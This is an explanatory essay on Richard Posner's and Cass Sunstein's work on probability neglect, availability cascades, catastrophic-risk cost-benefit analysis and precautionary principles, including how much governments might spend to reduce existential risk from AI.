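# Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein on probability neglect, catastrophic risk and AI

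## How people misjudge unlikely disasters: probability neglect and availability

Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein have both written at length about how governments should deal with unlikely disasters. Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, was a federal appeals judge for decades. Sunstein is a law professor who, from 2009 to 2012, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) argues that society spends too little on dangers that could end civilization, including superintelligent robots. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harm before anyone has shown it to be likely. His *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) discusses how much weight to give the worst outcome when dealing with terrorism and climate change.

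Posner writes about catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could, at worst, kill a large part of humanity or end civilization, whatever their probability. Sunstein covers a wider range of risks, including shark attacks and arsenic in tap water. Both measure a danger by its expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002), the Yale Law Journal essay that sets out much of his psychology of risk, gives the example of a 1/1,000 chance of losing $900, which has an expected loss of 90 cents. At 1/100,000, the expected loss is just under a penny. Someone might pay $100 to eliminate the first risk. That is far more than the expected loss, but economists don't object to caution as such. The problem arises if the same person would also pay $100 to eliminate the second risk, which is a hundred times less likely.

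The number of people exposed to a risk also matters to governments. A 1/500,000 chance of death is hardly worth worrying about for one person, but if 200 million people each face it, the expected number of deaths is 400.

### Probability neglect and its neighbors

People show probability neglect when they react to how bad an outcome is but give too little weight to how likely it is. Sunstein links it mainly to strong emotion, arguing that the more an outcome frightens people, the less its stated probability affects what they do. He calls this "quasi-rational" because nobody has a good reason to treat a 1% chance of a harm as nearly equal to a 99% chance of it.

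People are also insensitive to probability, though less so, when they are not frightened. In one study that Sunstein cites, by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, people offered on average the same insurance premium against risks of 1/100,000, 1/1,000,000 and 1/10,000,000. Each person saw only one of these figures, which means little without another for comparison. But people still respond too little to differences in probability when they see two risks side by side. In another study, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000, although the first reduction is three times as large.

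Probability neglect is different from risk aversion. A risk-averse person pays more than the expected loss to be safe, but she still pays less as the danger becomes less likely. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose among gambles, is closer to probability neglect. It holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, which explains why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy. Sunstein grants that one could call this a form of probability neglect. In prospect theory, though, the extra weight depends only on the probability, so a 1% chance gets the same weight whether it is a chance of losing $20 or of getting cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) base a test on this point in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. The test compares what people will pay to avoid a likely and an unlikely version of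 the same harm. Prospect theory gives no reason for the ratio between the two payments to change much when the harm is described more vividly, so if it does change, emotion is part of the cause.

People who rely on the availability heuristic judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sunstein gives examples from insurance. People who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance if there has been no recent flood. The share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as the memory fades. These people do estimate the probability, but badly, because they consider whether they can think of a case instead of how often the event happens. People showing probability neglect hardly consider the probability at all. One vivid news story can trigger both habits, and Sunstein admits that it is usually hard to tell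 them apart in real cases. His rule of thumb is that availability is the less likely explanation if people have heard the true figure and ignore it.

### How public talk makes a danger easy to recall

Which examples come to mind depends a good deal on what other people are talking about. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, first published in the Stanford Law Review in 1999, Kuran and Sunstein (2007) describe what they call an availability cascade, which usually begins with one striking event. Some people say they are worried. Others, who know little about the matter, take the worry as evidence and come to share it. Still others have private doubts but keep quiet or join in because they want approval. Each expression of concern brings the danger to the attention of more people, who then find it easier to recall, judge it more likely and speak up in turn.

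Nobody in the chain has to be foolish. People who lack information often do well to learn from others, and it is normal to care about one's reputation. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, only the availability heuristic departs from the economist's picture of a rational person. Some people, whom they call availability entrepreneurs, understand the process well enough to exploit it. Corporate campaigners who want limits on lawsuits publicize the most extravagant damages awards. Environmental groups publicize Chernobyl or Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built on an old chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often do good by forcing attention to problems the public has long ignored, but can also spread false beliefs that last for years and end up in law.

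Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in a draft of *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how large the effects of one event can be. The presidential inquiry expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly avoided reactor disaster, opened in the same month, and they argue that the accident and the film together stopped the building of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. They add that the coal and oil plants that took their place surely did more harm to health through air pollution alone. This account gives a lot of weight to one accident, since rising costs had already cut orders for reactors, but the public reaction was clearly out of proportion to the expected harm.

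### The shock and arsenic experiments

The best-known evidence for probability neglect comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and to name the most they would pay to avoid taking part. For some people the outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a painful but harmless electric shock. According to Sunstein, the median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, roughly in line with the expected loss. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10. People would therefore pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the penalty when the outcome was very unlikely, but less when it was nearly certain.

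Sunstein then ran his own test on 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, using figures close to those the US Environmental Protection Agency was using at the time. He randomly assigned each student to one of four groups. The risk was either 1/1,000,000 or 1/100,000, and the question either just mentioned cancer or described it as "very gruesome and intensely painful", eating away at the internal organs. Students ticked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". Zeckhauser and Sunstein later asked 67 students at Harvard Law School the same question.

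| Students and description | Mean (median) payment, risk of 1/1,000,000 | Mean (median) payment, risk of 1/100,000 | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71.25 ($25) | $194.44 ($100) | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $132.95 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59.21 ($25) | $241 ($100) | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 ($200) | $250 ($100) | 1.2 |

A tenfold increase in risk never produced close to a tenfold increase in payment. At Chicago the overall mean only about doubled, from about $104 to $221, which is evidence of a general insensitivity to probability. The evidence that emotion increases this insensitivity is much weaker. The ratio is smaller under the vivid description in both schools, as Sunstein predicted, but he acknowledges that the difference at Chicago was not statistically significant. The higher risk added nearly as much to the mean payment there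 under the vivid description ($108) as under the plain one ($123). The ratios differ mostly because students who read the vivid version offered more to remove the smaller risk. The answer sheet may also have limited the ratios, since a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk had no way to offer ten times as much for the larger. The Harvard pattern is more striking, but the two vivid groups there had only 13 and 15 members.

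Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, draw the stronger conclusion that willingness to pay did not vary with the risk at all once the cancer was vivid. They add a second experiment that reverses the shock question, in which people said how much they would want to be paid to accept some chance of a shock. That amount did not vary between a 1% chance and certainty.

Anger seems to work much as fear does. Sunstein cites studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which people blame on someone else, with radon, a natural gas that collects in basements. People reacted the same way to a 1/100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1/1,000,000 risk. Outrage over nuclear waste affected their reactions practically as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

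### Later tests

The 2001 paper also included an experiment about hope, which has failed to replicate. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss, but when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did, suggesting that low odds matter less when the prize is exciting. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the choice with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that reran 28 psychology findings in laboratories around the world. They found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's replication record for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists this as the only replication of the paper and has no entry for the shock experiment, which Sunstein relies on. The failed replication does not refute the claim about fear, but it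 should lower confidence in it, because Rottenstreich and Hsee derived both claims from the same theory.

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides better support. In the first study, 40 students in Basel said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as memory loss or insomnia. They then chose between pairs of drugs with stated chances of side effects, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with the sum that student had named for it. The two sets of choices should have matched if only value and probability mattered, but they differed 46% of the time. A second study, with 80 students and pleasant outcomes (hotel amenities), found a similar gap.

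The third study, with 96 students, hid the information behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones they opened. When money was at stake, the choices of 73% of the students best fitted a rule that multiplies outcomes by probabilities. When side effects were at stake, only 20% fitted that rule best, and 76% best fitted a rule based on the worst outcome, regardless of its probability. In the money problems, students opened boxes with probabilities as often as boxes with outcomes, about 5.5 times each. In the side-effect problems, they opened probabilities 4.0 times and outcomes 4.5 times. So they still looked up the probabilities of side effects but apparently made less use of them. Pachur and colleagues also found that pure neglect fitted the side-effect choices about as well as a version of prospect theory in which people distort probabilities more for emotional outcomes.

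McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that most of this pattern has to do with money and not with emotion. Anyone can take 1% of $20, but nobody knows how to take 1% of a shock or a sleepless night, so people judge by the outcome itself. *Money does not stink*, an experiment in which participants actually lost money or smelled something foul, found less sensitivity to probability for the odors, but that fits either explanation. Separating the two requires comparing non-monetary outcomes that differ only in how upsetting they are. Sunstein's arsenic study did this, and it is where the statistical support for the role of emotion is weakest. It is well established that people respond too little to differences among small probabilities, but how much fear adds is less certain than Sunstein's later summaries suggest.

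### Panic and indifference

These mechanisms can also lead people to ignore a risk. In a draft, Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an "unavailability bias". When people can't think of an example, they discount the risk and do nothing. In his 2002 essay, Sunstein describes people sorting situations into "safe" and "unsafe", with little in between. In experiments on insurance against rare losses, people tend either to treat the risk as zero and pay little or nothing, or to pay far more than the expected loss. In another study, 90% of people who were told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seat belt. That answer is forgivable for a single trip, but it is a bad one for a lifetime of driving or for a country deciding on a seat belt law.

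People can move a risk from "safe" to "dangerous" while the facts stay the same. In the summer of 2001, American newspapers and broadcasters covered shark attacks heavily. Sunstein counted 940 references to them in a news database in a single month, and new regulations followed, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. People are likely to keep treating a danger as safe if it has never produced a memorable case, however large its expected loss. This is one reason they neglect catastrophic risks, and Posner gives his own list of reasons. Psychology alone cannot settle whether people will overreact to a new danger such as AI or neglect it.

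Sunstein discussed the second error in *Worst-Case Scenarios: The Problem of Neglect* (2012), which he wrote for The New Republic after Hurricane Sandy. Some people had ignored official warnings, as others had before Hurricane Katrina. He gives several causes. Many people think they are unusually immune to danger, just as most drivers in some studies rate themselves better than average. Some dislike thinking about the worst case so much that they look for reasons to dismiss it. Availability can also cause complacency, because people who easily recall false alarms will assume the next warning is false too. Complacency also spreads within a group, much as alarm does.

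Sunstein's remedy is to use the same habits of mind in the other direction. People who are reminded of cases in which things went wrong, and who focus on the worst outcome, will probably try to avoid it. The 2002 essay had already recommended this to governments that want citizens to take a serious danger seriously, and defended it against the charge of manipulation so long as the government is democratically accountable. The remedy needs a disaster that people remember, and there is none for a danger without precedent. Because it works by making people think less about probability, it also does not help them judge how much precaution is enough. The alarm it creates is hard to undo. Sunstein notes that talking about a remote risk tends to raise concern even when most of the talk is reassurance, and his best advice to a government that wants to calm people is to change the subject.

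Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often change behavior, though far less than standard theory predicts when emotions run high. Some people curb their own anxiety by reminding themselves of the odds. People also consider probability more when ignoring it would clearly burden them. For example, frequent travelers, who would bear most of the expense and delay of extra precautions, will pay less than other people to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. Markets probably help too, since some attentive buyers and workers are enough to move prices and wages. Sunstein's last exception, which matters most for catastrophic risk, is for cases where nobody can assign a probability. He allows that focusing on the worst case may then be reasonable.

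## Posner's case for spending more on catastrophic risks, and the place of AI in it

Posner says little about AI in *Catastrophe*. He warns that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", a passage that the law professor Jeffrey Rosen quoted in *Risky Business* (2004), his review for Slate. Posner adds that the robots might use mind control to prevent any revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*. But he fully analyzes only four dangers: asteroid strikes, a particle accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism.

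Reviewers read the warning differently. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review for economists, says Posner quickly dismisses superintelligent machines because they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance. Huebert's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (Mises Daily, 2006), a libertarian attack on the book, describes Posner as "disturbed" by the prospect. Peter McCluskey (2005), an investor who reviewed *Catastrophe* on his blog, was disappointed to find so little about AI. He guessed that Posner saw it as an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve.

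These readings are compatible, since Posner could take the danger seriously without analyzing it. He also thought that distant dangers already needed attention. In the book's fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he writes that the total risk will be greater in several decades than it is now, which leaves time to prepare for the worst dangers. "But we must begin," he adds. By 2026 AI systems were doing skilled work in programming and mathematics that no machine could do when he wrote the book. Economists had also begun to estimate how much a country should pay to prevent an AI catastrophe.

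### Posner's reasons for neglect

In his second chapter, *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, Posner complains that these risks get less attention than the federal deficit or drug addiction. The US government was spending about $120 billion a year on research and development, and nobody had estimated how much of it went toward protecting against catastrophic risks.

Some of Posner's explanations are close to Sunstein's, but he puts more weight on how people regard science. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) reviews his explanations. One is scientific illiteracy. Only a third of American adults know what a molecule is, and little more than half know that the earth takes a year to go around the sun, so many people cannot follow a technical warning. People have also heard too many false prophecies of doom. In January 1991, the astronomer Carl Sagan said on television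 that burning oil fields in the Gulf War could have effects like those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused a "year without a summer" and widespread crop failures. The oil fields burned, but the summer was normal. And because science has done so much for human welfare, people tend to overrate its benefits and underrate its dangers.

Huebert reports Posner's complaint that science fiction makes people regard catastrophes as fantasy, while Stone takes him to mean that films and novels can also exaggerate the danger. Both effects are plausible, and Posner's own picture of the robots comes from a film. In a 2005 talk, which Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* summarizes, he spoke of an "imagination cost", meaning that such hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they see one happen. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*,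 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2005) concludes from the book that films have made the outcomes easy enough to picture, but that people can't judge the probabilities when there is no historical record.

Other causes would remain even if everyone reasoned well. Posner set them out in a chapter on the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and other disasters, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has slightly less than a 10% chance of happening within ten years, so a politician with a short term will probably leave office before it comes. Officials have too many other problems to consider every remote danger. Small countries may do nothing in the hope that large ones will pay for everyone's protection.

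### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis asks whether a precaution would reduce the expected loss by more than it costs. For most catastrophic risks nobody knows the probability. Posner gives no figure for the chance of human extinction, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) notes that he rates it "significant". His solution is to work backward from what the government already spends. If C is yearly spending against a disaster and L is the loss it would cause, then the yearly probability that the spending implies is

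P = C / L

A government that spends $1 billion a year to avert a $100 billion disaster is acting as if the disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year. If independent evidence suggests the chance is far higher, the government may be spending too little.

To estimate L, Posner has to put a price on human lives. Economists infer this price from what people pay to avoid small risks. If someone would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, economists value her life at $7 million, which was the median estimate for American workers in their prime. Posner accepts this approach for ordinary risks but cuts the value about a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million.

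The result of his asteroid calculation depends heavily on that cut. NASA was spending about $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometers across could kill all 6 billion people then alive. Posner doubles that number to count the future people who would never be born, and prices each life at $50,000, for a total loss of $600 trillion. Spending $4 million a year to avoid that loss implies an annual probability of 1 in 150 million, which Parson rounds to 1 in 100 million. Posner elsewhere puts the actual probability at 1 in 75 million, so the spending looks roughly right.

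An asteroid 2 kilometers across might kill 1.5 billion people, and one strikes about every 250,000 years. Posner considers that frequent enough to use a more normal value of $2 million per life, which makes the loss $3 quadrillion. The same $4 million would match the expected annual loss only if the yearly probability of a strike were about 1 in 750 million, but the actual probability is some 3,000 times higher. The expected loss is therefore $12 billion a year, and Posner concludes that the government should spend more.

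He applies the same division to bioterrorism and climate change:

| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Other estimates of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km asteroid | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 75 million a year |
| 2 km asteroid | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 a year |
| Bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year (Parson's guess) |
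| Abrupt climate change (US losses) | Nearly $2 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 1,000 to several percent over a century |

The climate figure in the table is from Parson, who corrected an arithmetic error in the book that had made the implied probability ten times too small. He adds that Posner left out about $3 billion of yearly spending on technology. If that spending is included and the disaster is a few decades away, the implied probability is about 1 in 10,000 a year. This is within the range of expert estimates, so the case for spending more on climate change is much weaker than Posner thought, at least by this method.

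### Objections to the method

Parson's main technical objection is that Posner compares total spending with the total expected loss, rather than considering how much good the next dollar would do. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and spending E lowers its probability according to P = kE^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how well spending works. Spending plus expected loss is then lowest when E / L = aP. Posner's rule leaves out the a, so it is exact only if a equals 1, meaning that 1% more spending always cuts the probability by about 1%. The right amount to spend on a danger is zero if nothing can reduce it, however terrible it is, and may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure would remove it.

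Posner accepts the point in his 2008 chapter, where he calls the result "just a clue" and gives an example. Suppose the $2 billion spent on biodefense has already cut the yearly chance of a huge attack from 1% to 0.01%. The remaining expected loss would still be $100 billion a year, but there might be no further measure worth buying. Extra spending could even do harm, because putting more people to work on defense would increase the number who know how to mount an attack.

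Parson tolerates the rule as a rough guide, on the grounds that Posner uses it only to compare numbers that are far apart. This defense works well for the 2-kilometer asteroid. In Parson's formula, $4 million a year would be the right amount only if *a* were about 1/3,000, in which case doubling the budget would lower the risk by roughly 0.02%. More telescopes and work on deflecting asteroids would very likely lower it by more than that. The defense doesn't work for the 10-kilometer asteroid or climate change, where the numbers are close together.

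The hundredfold cut in the value of life is harder to defend. Posner argues that studies of what people pay for safety do not cover such tiny risks, and that people tend to ignore risks this small. He adds that willingness to pay changes in unexpected ways when risks are very large, so it may also do so when they are very small. Parson finds none of this persuasive, because a lack of studies is no evidence for a lower value and people overestimate small risks that they dread. Sunstein's arsenic experiment is also evidence against the cut. Under the plain description, the Chicago students' average offers work out at $71 million per life for the one-in-a-million risk, but only about $19 million for the larger one.

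The cut also has the strange result that the death of everyone costs a fifth as much as the death of a quarter of humanity. But Posner uses it only to get a low estimate of the loss, so removing it strengthens his conclusion. At $5 million per life, extinction would cost $60 quadrillion, and NASA's $4 million would imply a probability of 1 in 15 billion for the 10-kilometer asteroid, which is 1/200 of the actual probability.

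Posner's conclusion about the particle accelerator is more sensitive to his assumptions. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island in 2000, physicists had considered whether it might create a "strangelet", a particle that could convert all the matter around it and shrink the earth to a ball 100 meters wide. Posner guesses that the collider's benefits are worth $250 million a year and puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year. With extinction valued at $600 trillion, the expected loss is $60 million a year. Parson calculates that this loss turns a net benefit of $400 million over the life of the project into a net loss of $100 million. But if the benefits are only $200 million a year, the collider is a bad investment even with no risk. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 500 million, the upper limit set by a team at the European laboratory CERN, the risk hardly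 affects the result.

Such tiny probabilities are themselves doubtful. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on how courts should handle a lawsuit against a later collider, Johnson borrows Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg's argument that an expert's estimate holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Journals retract more than 6 in every 100,000 papers in one large medical database, so the chance of a serious mistake is far greater than 1 in 500 million. A mistake in the safety analysis would leave the true probability unknown, though it would not mean that the collider was dangerous.

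Rosen's more basic objection is to ask what Posner's elaborate calculations were for. He points out that Posner admits his figures are "arbitrary" and ends by suggesting that officials could just tell Congress the odds of disaster and the cost of closing the collider. Rosen argues that people disagree about what makes a risk serious, since some look at how unlikely it is and others at how bad it would be or whether it threatens children. He thinks only politics can settle such disputes.

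Posner wants cost-benefit analysis to inform the decision, not make it, and for asteroids it does this well. Hardly anyone objects to looking for them, so the question is mostly about money. Rosen's objection is much stronger when safety conflicts with something else people value. Parson makes a similar point about the collider, where the only evident way to limit the risk is to stop or restrict the research, and about bioterrorism, where the remedies limit civil liberties. AI is more like these two cases than like asteroids, since the research creates the danger and many people want its benefits.

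Posner would give experts a larger role in such decisions. He proposes a "science court" to review dangerous government research projects and a federal board that could forbid any research that poses an "undue risk" to human survival. Rosen doubts that the United States would adopt many of Posner's proposals. McCluskey expects a science court to favor researchers' interests, and cites the specialist patent appeals court, which he believes special interests came to dominate. The federal board could in principle cover private AI research, but its members would have as much trouble estimating the risk as everyone else.

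### Applying the method to AI

To apply Posner's method to AI, suppose the United States spends $1 billion a year, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, on preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill all 340 million of its people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of 1 in 3.4 million a year. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance of such a catastrophe over the next 20 years puts it at about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 1,700 times higher. Even with Posner's low valuation of extinction, $600 trillion, their estimate would be about 300 times higher than the implied probability.

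A gap that large suggests the country is spending too little, but there are two difficulties. Fischhoff says nobody can know that society is doing too little about a risk without knowing how big the risk is, and he calls this the weakest link in Posner's argument. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters, but the 1% for AI is a matter of judgment. Parson raises the other difficulty, which is estimating what more spending would achieve. Astronomers can say roughly what a new telescope would find, but it is much harder to say how far another billion dollars would reduce the danger from AI.

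In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts with a similar calculation but works from the risk to the spending. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. Jones compares this level of spending with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

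Jones makes the 5% figure depend on how effective the spending would be, which Posner's rule leaves out. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified. Jones gets this result without placing any value on future generations, while half of Posner's $600 trillion stands for people not yet born. Jones's conclusion therefore doesn't rely on a controversial view about what we owe them. But it does assume the risk is real, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like his assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them.

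*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure. Its model assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year but could also cause a disaster, and it estimates what share of their consumption people should be willing to pay every year to guarantee the growth without the disaster. Even at the very low odds of disaster that the paper attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, paying at least 10% would be worthwhile. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy, and the paper calls the underinvestment "colossal". But the 10% is for removing the risk completely, which nobody is offering to do. Like Posner's totals, it does not show how much a government should spend on measures that might reduce the risk a little.

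All these calculations also treat one catastrophe at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that this can go wrong when disasters are global, because each one affects how much it is worth paying to prevent the others. A government that accepted separate arguments for spending 5% of GDP on each of several dangers would soon run into this problem. Martin and Pindyck recommend considering all the major threats together.

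Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the political case for this kind of reasoning in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more about global catastrophic risks. They advise longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, to campaign for policy based on cost-benefit analysis and commit to following it in politics, even though longtermists' own moral views would justify spending more. They think governments should pay for projects aimed mainly at the distant future only if people alive today are willing to fund them. Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to leave both the present generation and the long-term future much better off than current policy does.

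## Sunstein's rules for precaution when probabilities are unknown

Posner's method yields a probability, but that figure is useful only if someone has an independent estimate to compare it with. Sunstein has written several times about what governments should do when nobody has such an estimate. He starts by rejecting a popular answer, the precautionary principle.

### Risks on every side

The precautionary principle comes in many versions, and Sunstein does not object to the weakest. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is a modest demand, because governments routinely act without certainty. Stronger versions require regulators to intervene whenever an activity might harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is weak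 and the precaution expensive.

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle is incoherent because precautions create dangers of their own. Banning the insecticide DDT protects birds but removes a cheap way to fight malaria. Strict rules on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage, but they might also keep cheap food from hungry people. A regulator who took the principle literally could neither allow DDT nor ban it. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, makes the same point about AI. AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity, so a government cannot use the principle to determine whether building it is riskier than refraining.

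The precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some risks. Because of the availability heuristic, they think of certain dangers and not others, and they usually dislike losing what they have more than missing a benefit they never had. Different cultures therefore apply the same principle to different dangers.

Sunstein's argument is weaker when the risks on each side are very unequal. A regulator choosing between a small economic loss and a real chance of extinction can easily tell which is the greater risk. Sunstein accepts this. He pays close attention to costs and benefits but keeps a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks.

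### Two narrower principles

By the time of *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein had two such principles. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm cannot be undone and regulators know little about its size or likelihood. They should then pay something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The idea comes from finance, where investors buy options to put off a decision until they know more. An option is worth more if its owner expects to learn a lot while waiting. One natural application to AI is the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A company can withhold the weights and still publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they're out.

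Irreversibility can also be a reason against a precaution. A country that replaces its power plants to slow climate change cannot recover the money if the danger turns out to be small. So the principle supports paying for flexibility, but it does not automatically favor the most cautious policy.

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special measures against the worst outcomes. Like Posner, he thinks the public and politicians neglect unlikely catastrophes, which is a reason to do cost-benefit analysis properly. But he also argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is not enough for some catastrophes, because nobody can assign them a probability or calculate an expected loss.

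### Knightian uncertainty and the maximin rule

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Sunstein uses "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One of John Maynard Keynes's examples was the price of copper in twenty years. Often people know a little more. For example, they may be confident that a probability lies between 1% and 5% but not know where in that range, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. When people cannot even name the outcomes, he calls it ignorance.

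In his 2002 essay on probability neglect, Sunstein allowed that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign probabilities. In a 2024 article on regulation under uncertainty, he works out when that is sensible. He first considers some simpler methods. Regulators can wait for more information, but people may die in the meantime, as they did in the coronavirus pandemic. Regulators can also treat every outcome as equally likely, but that is as arbitrary as any other guess.

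Break-even analysis works better when the uncertainty has limits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, whatever the probabilities within that range. The same reasoning counts against banning a use of AI that costs society $500 million and brings at least $600 million in benefits. But break-even analysis gives no answer if both the costs and the benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion, or if the possible harms include human extinction.

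When probabilities are unknown, the maximin rule tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. The rule favors B. If you knew that A had a 99.99999% chance of paying out, you might reasonably choose A, but in the example you know nothing about the odds.

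Gardiner took his defense of the rule from John Rawls, who had used it in his theory of justice. Rawls thought it made most sense under three conditions:

- There are no reliable probabilities.
- The person choosing cares very little for what they might gain by taking the risk.
- The worst outcome of the riskier option is one that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any fantasy about the end of the world would justify precautions. He thinks climate change and genetically modified crops meet the conditions. The philosopher Jon Elster argued similarly about nuclear power. Sunstein says the examples of modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

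### Four objections to the rule

Sunstein answers four objections, starting with the one he finds weakest, that the rule is trivial. Anyone would pay a dollar to remove a danger of catastrophe, and would not need a rule to decide. Sunstein agrees that real disputes are rarely so easy. Removing the worst cases for climate change would require very large and immediate cuts in emissions, which would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. Removing the worst cases for AI would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. So the rule is interesting only if it can sometimes justify precautions that require large sacrifices, and in those cases Rawls's second condition does not hold.

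Economists have long objected that the maximin rule assumes infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions of people. The rule would reject the drug, which can't be right. Sunstein replies that the probability is known in such examples, while the rule is meant for cases where it isn't. He concedes that the objection can still work under bounded uncertainty. If everyone knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a regulator who insists on eliminating the risk at any price is being too cautious.

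Other economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. On this view, someone who takes the subway evidently thinks an attack on it that day is very unlikely. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this does not mean that the dogs know the odds. He doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

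Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Sunstein asks what such a number is based on. Phillips-Robins thinks policymakers can't avoid the problem by refusing to give a number, because doing nothing amounts to betting that the danger is small. He thinks they should try to improve their estimates instead. He adds that Gardiner's demand for a realistic threat reintroduces probabilities, because someone has to decide how likely a threat must be to count as realistic.

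Sunstein is right that having to choose doesn't give anyone evidence. But Phillips-Robins's point about realistic threats is hard to answer. A government that worries about AI and ignores an alien invasion has already made a rough judgment of probability, even if it can't give a figure.

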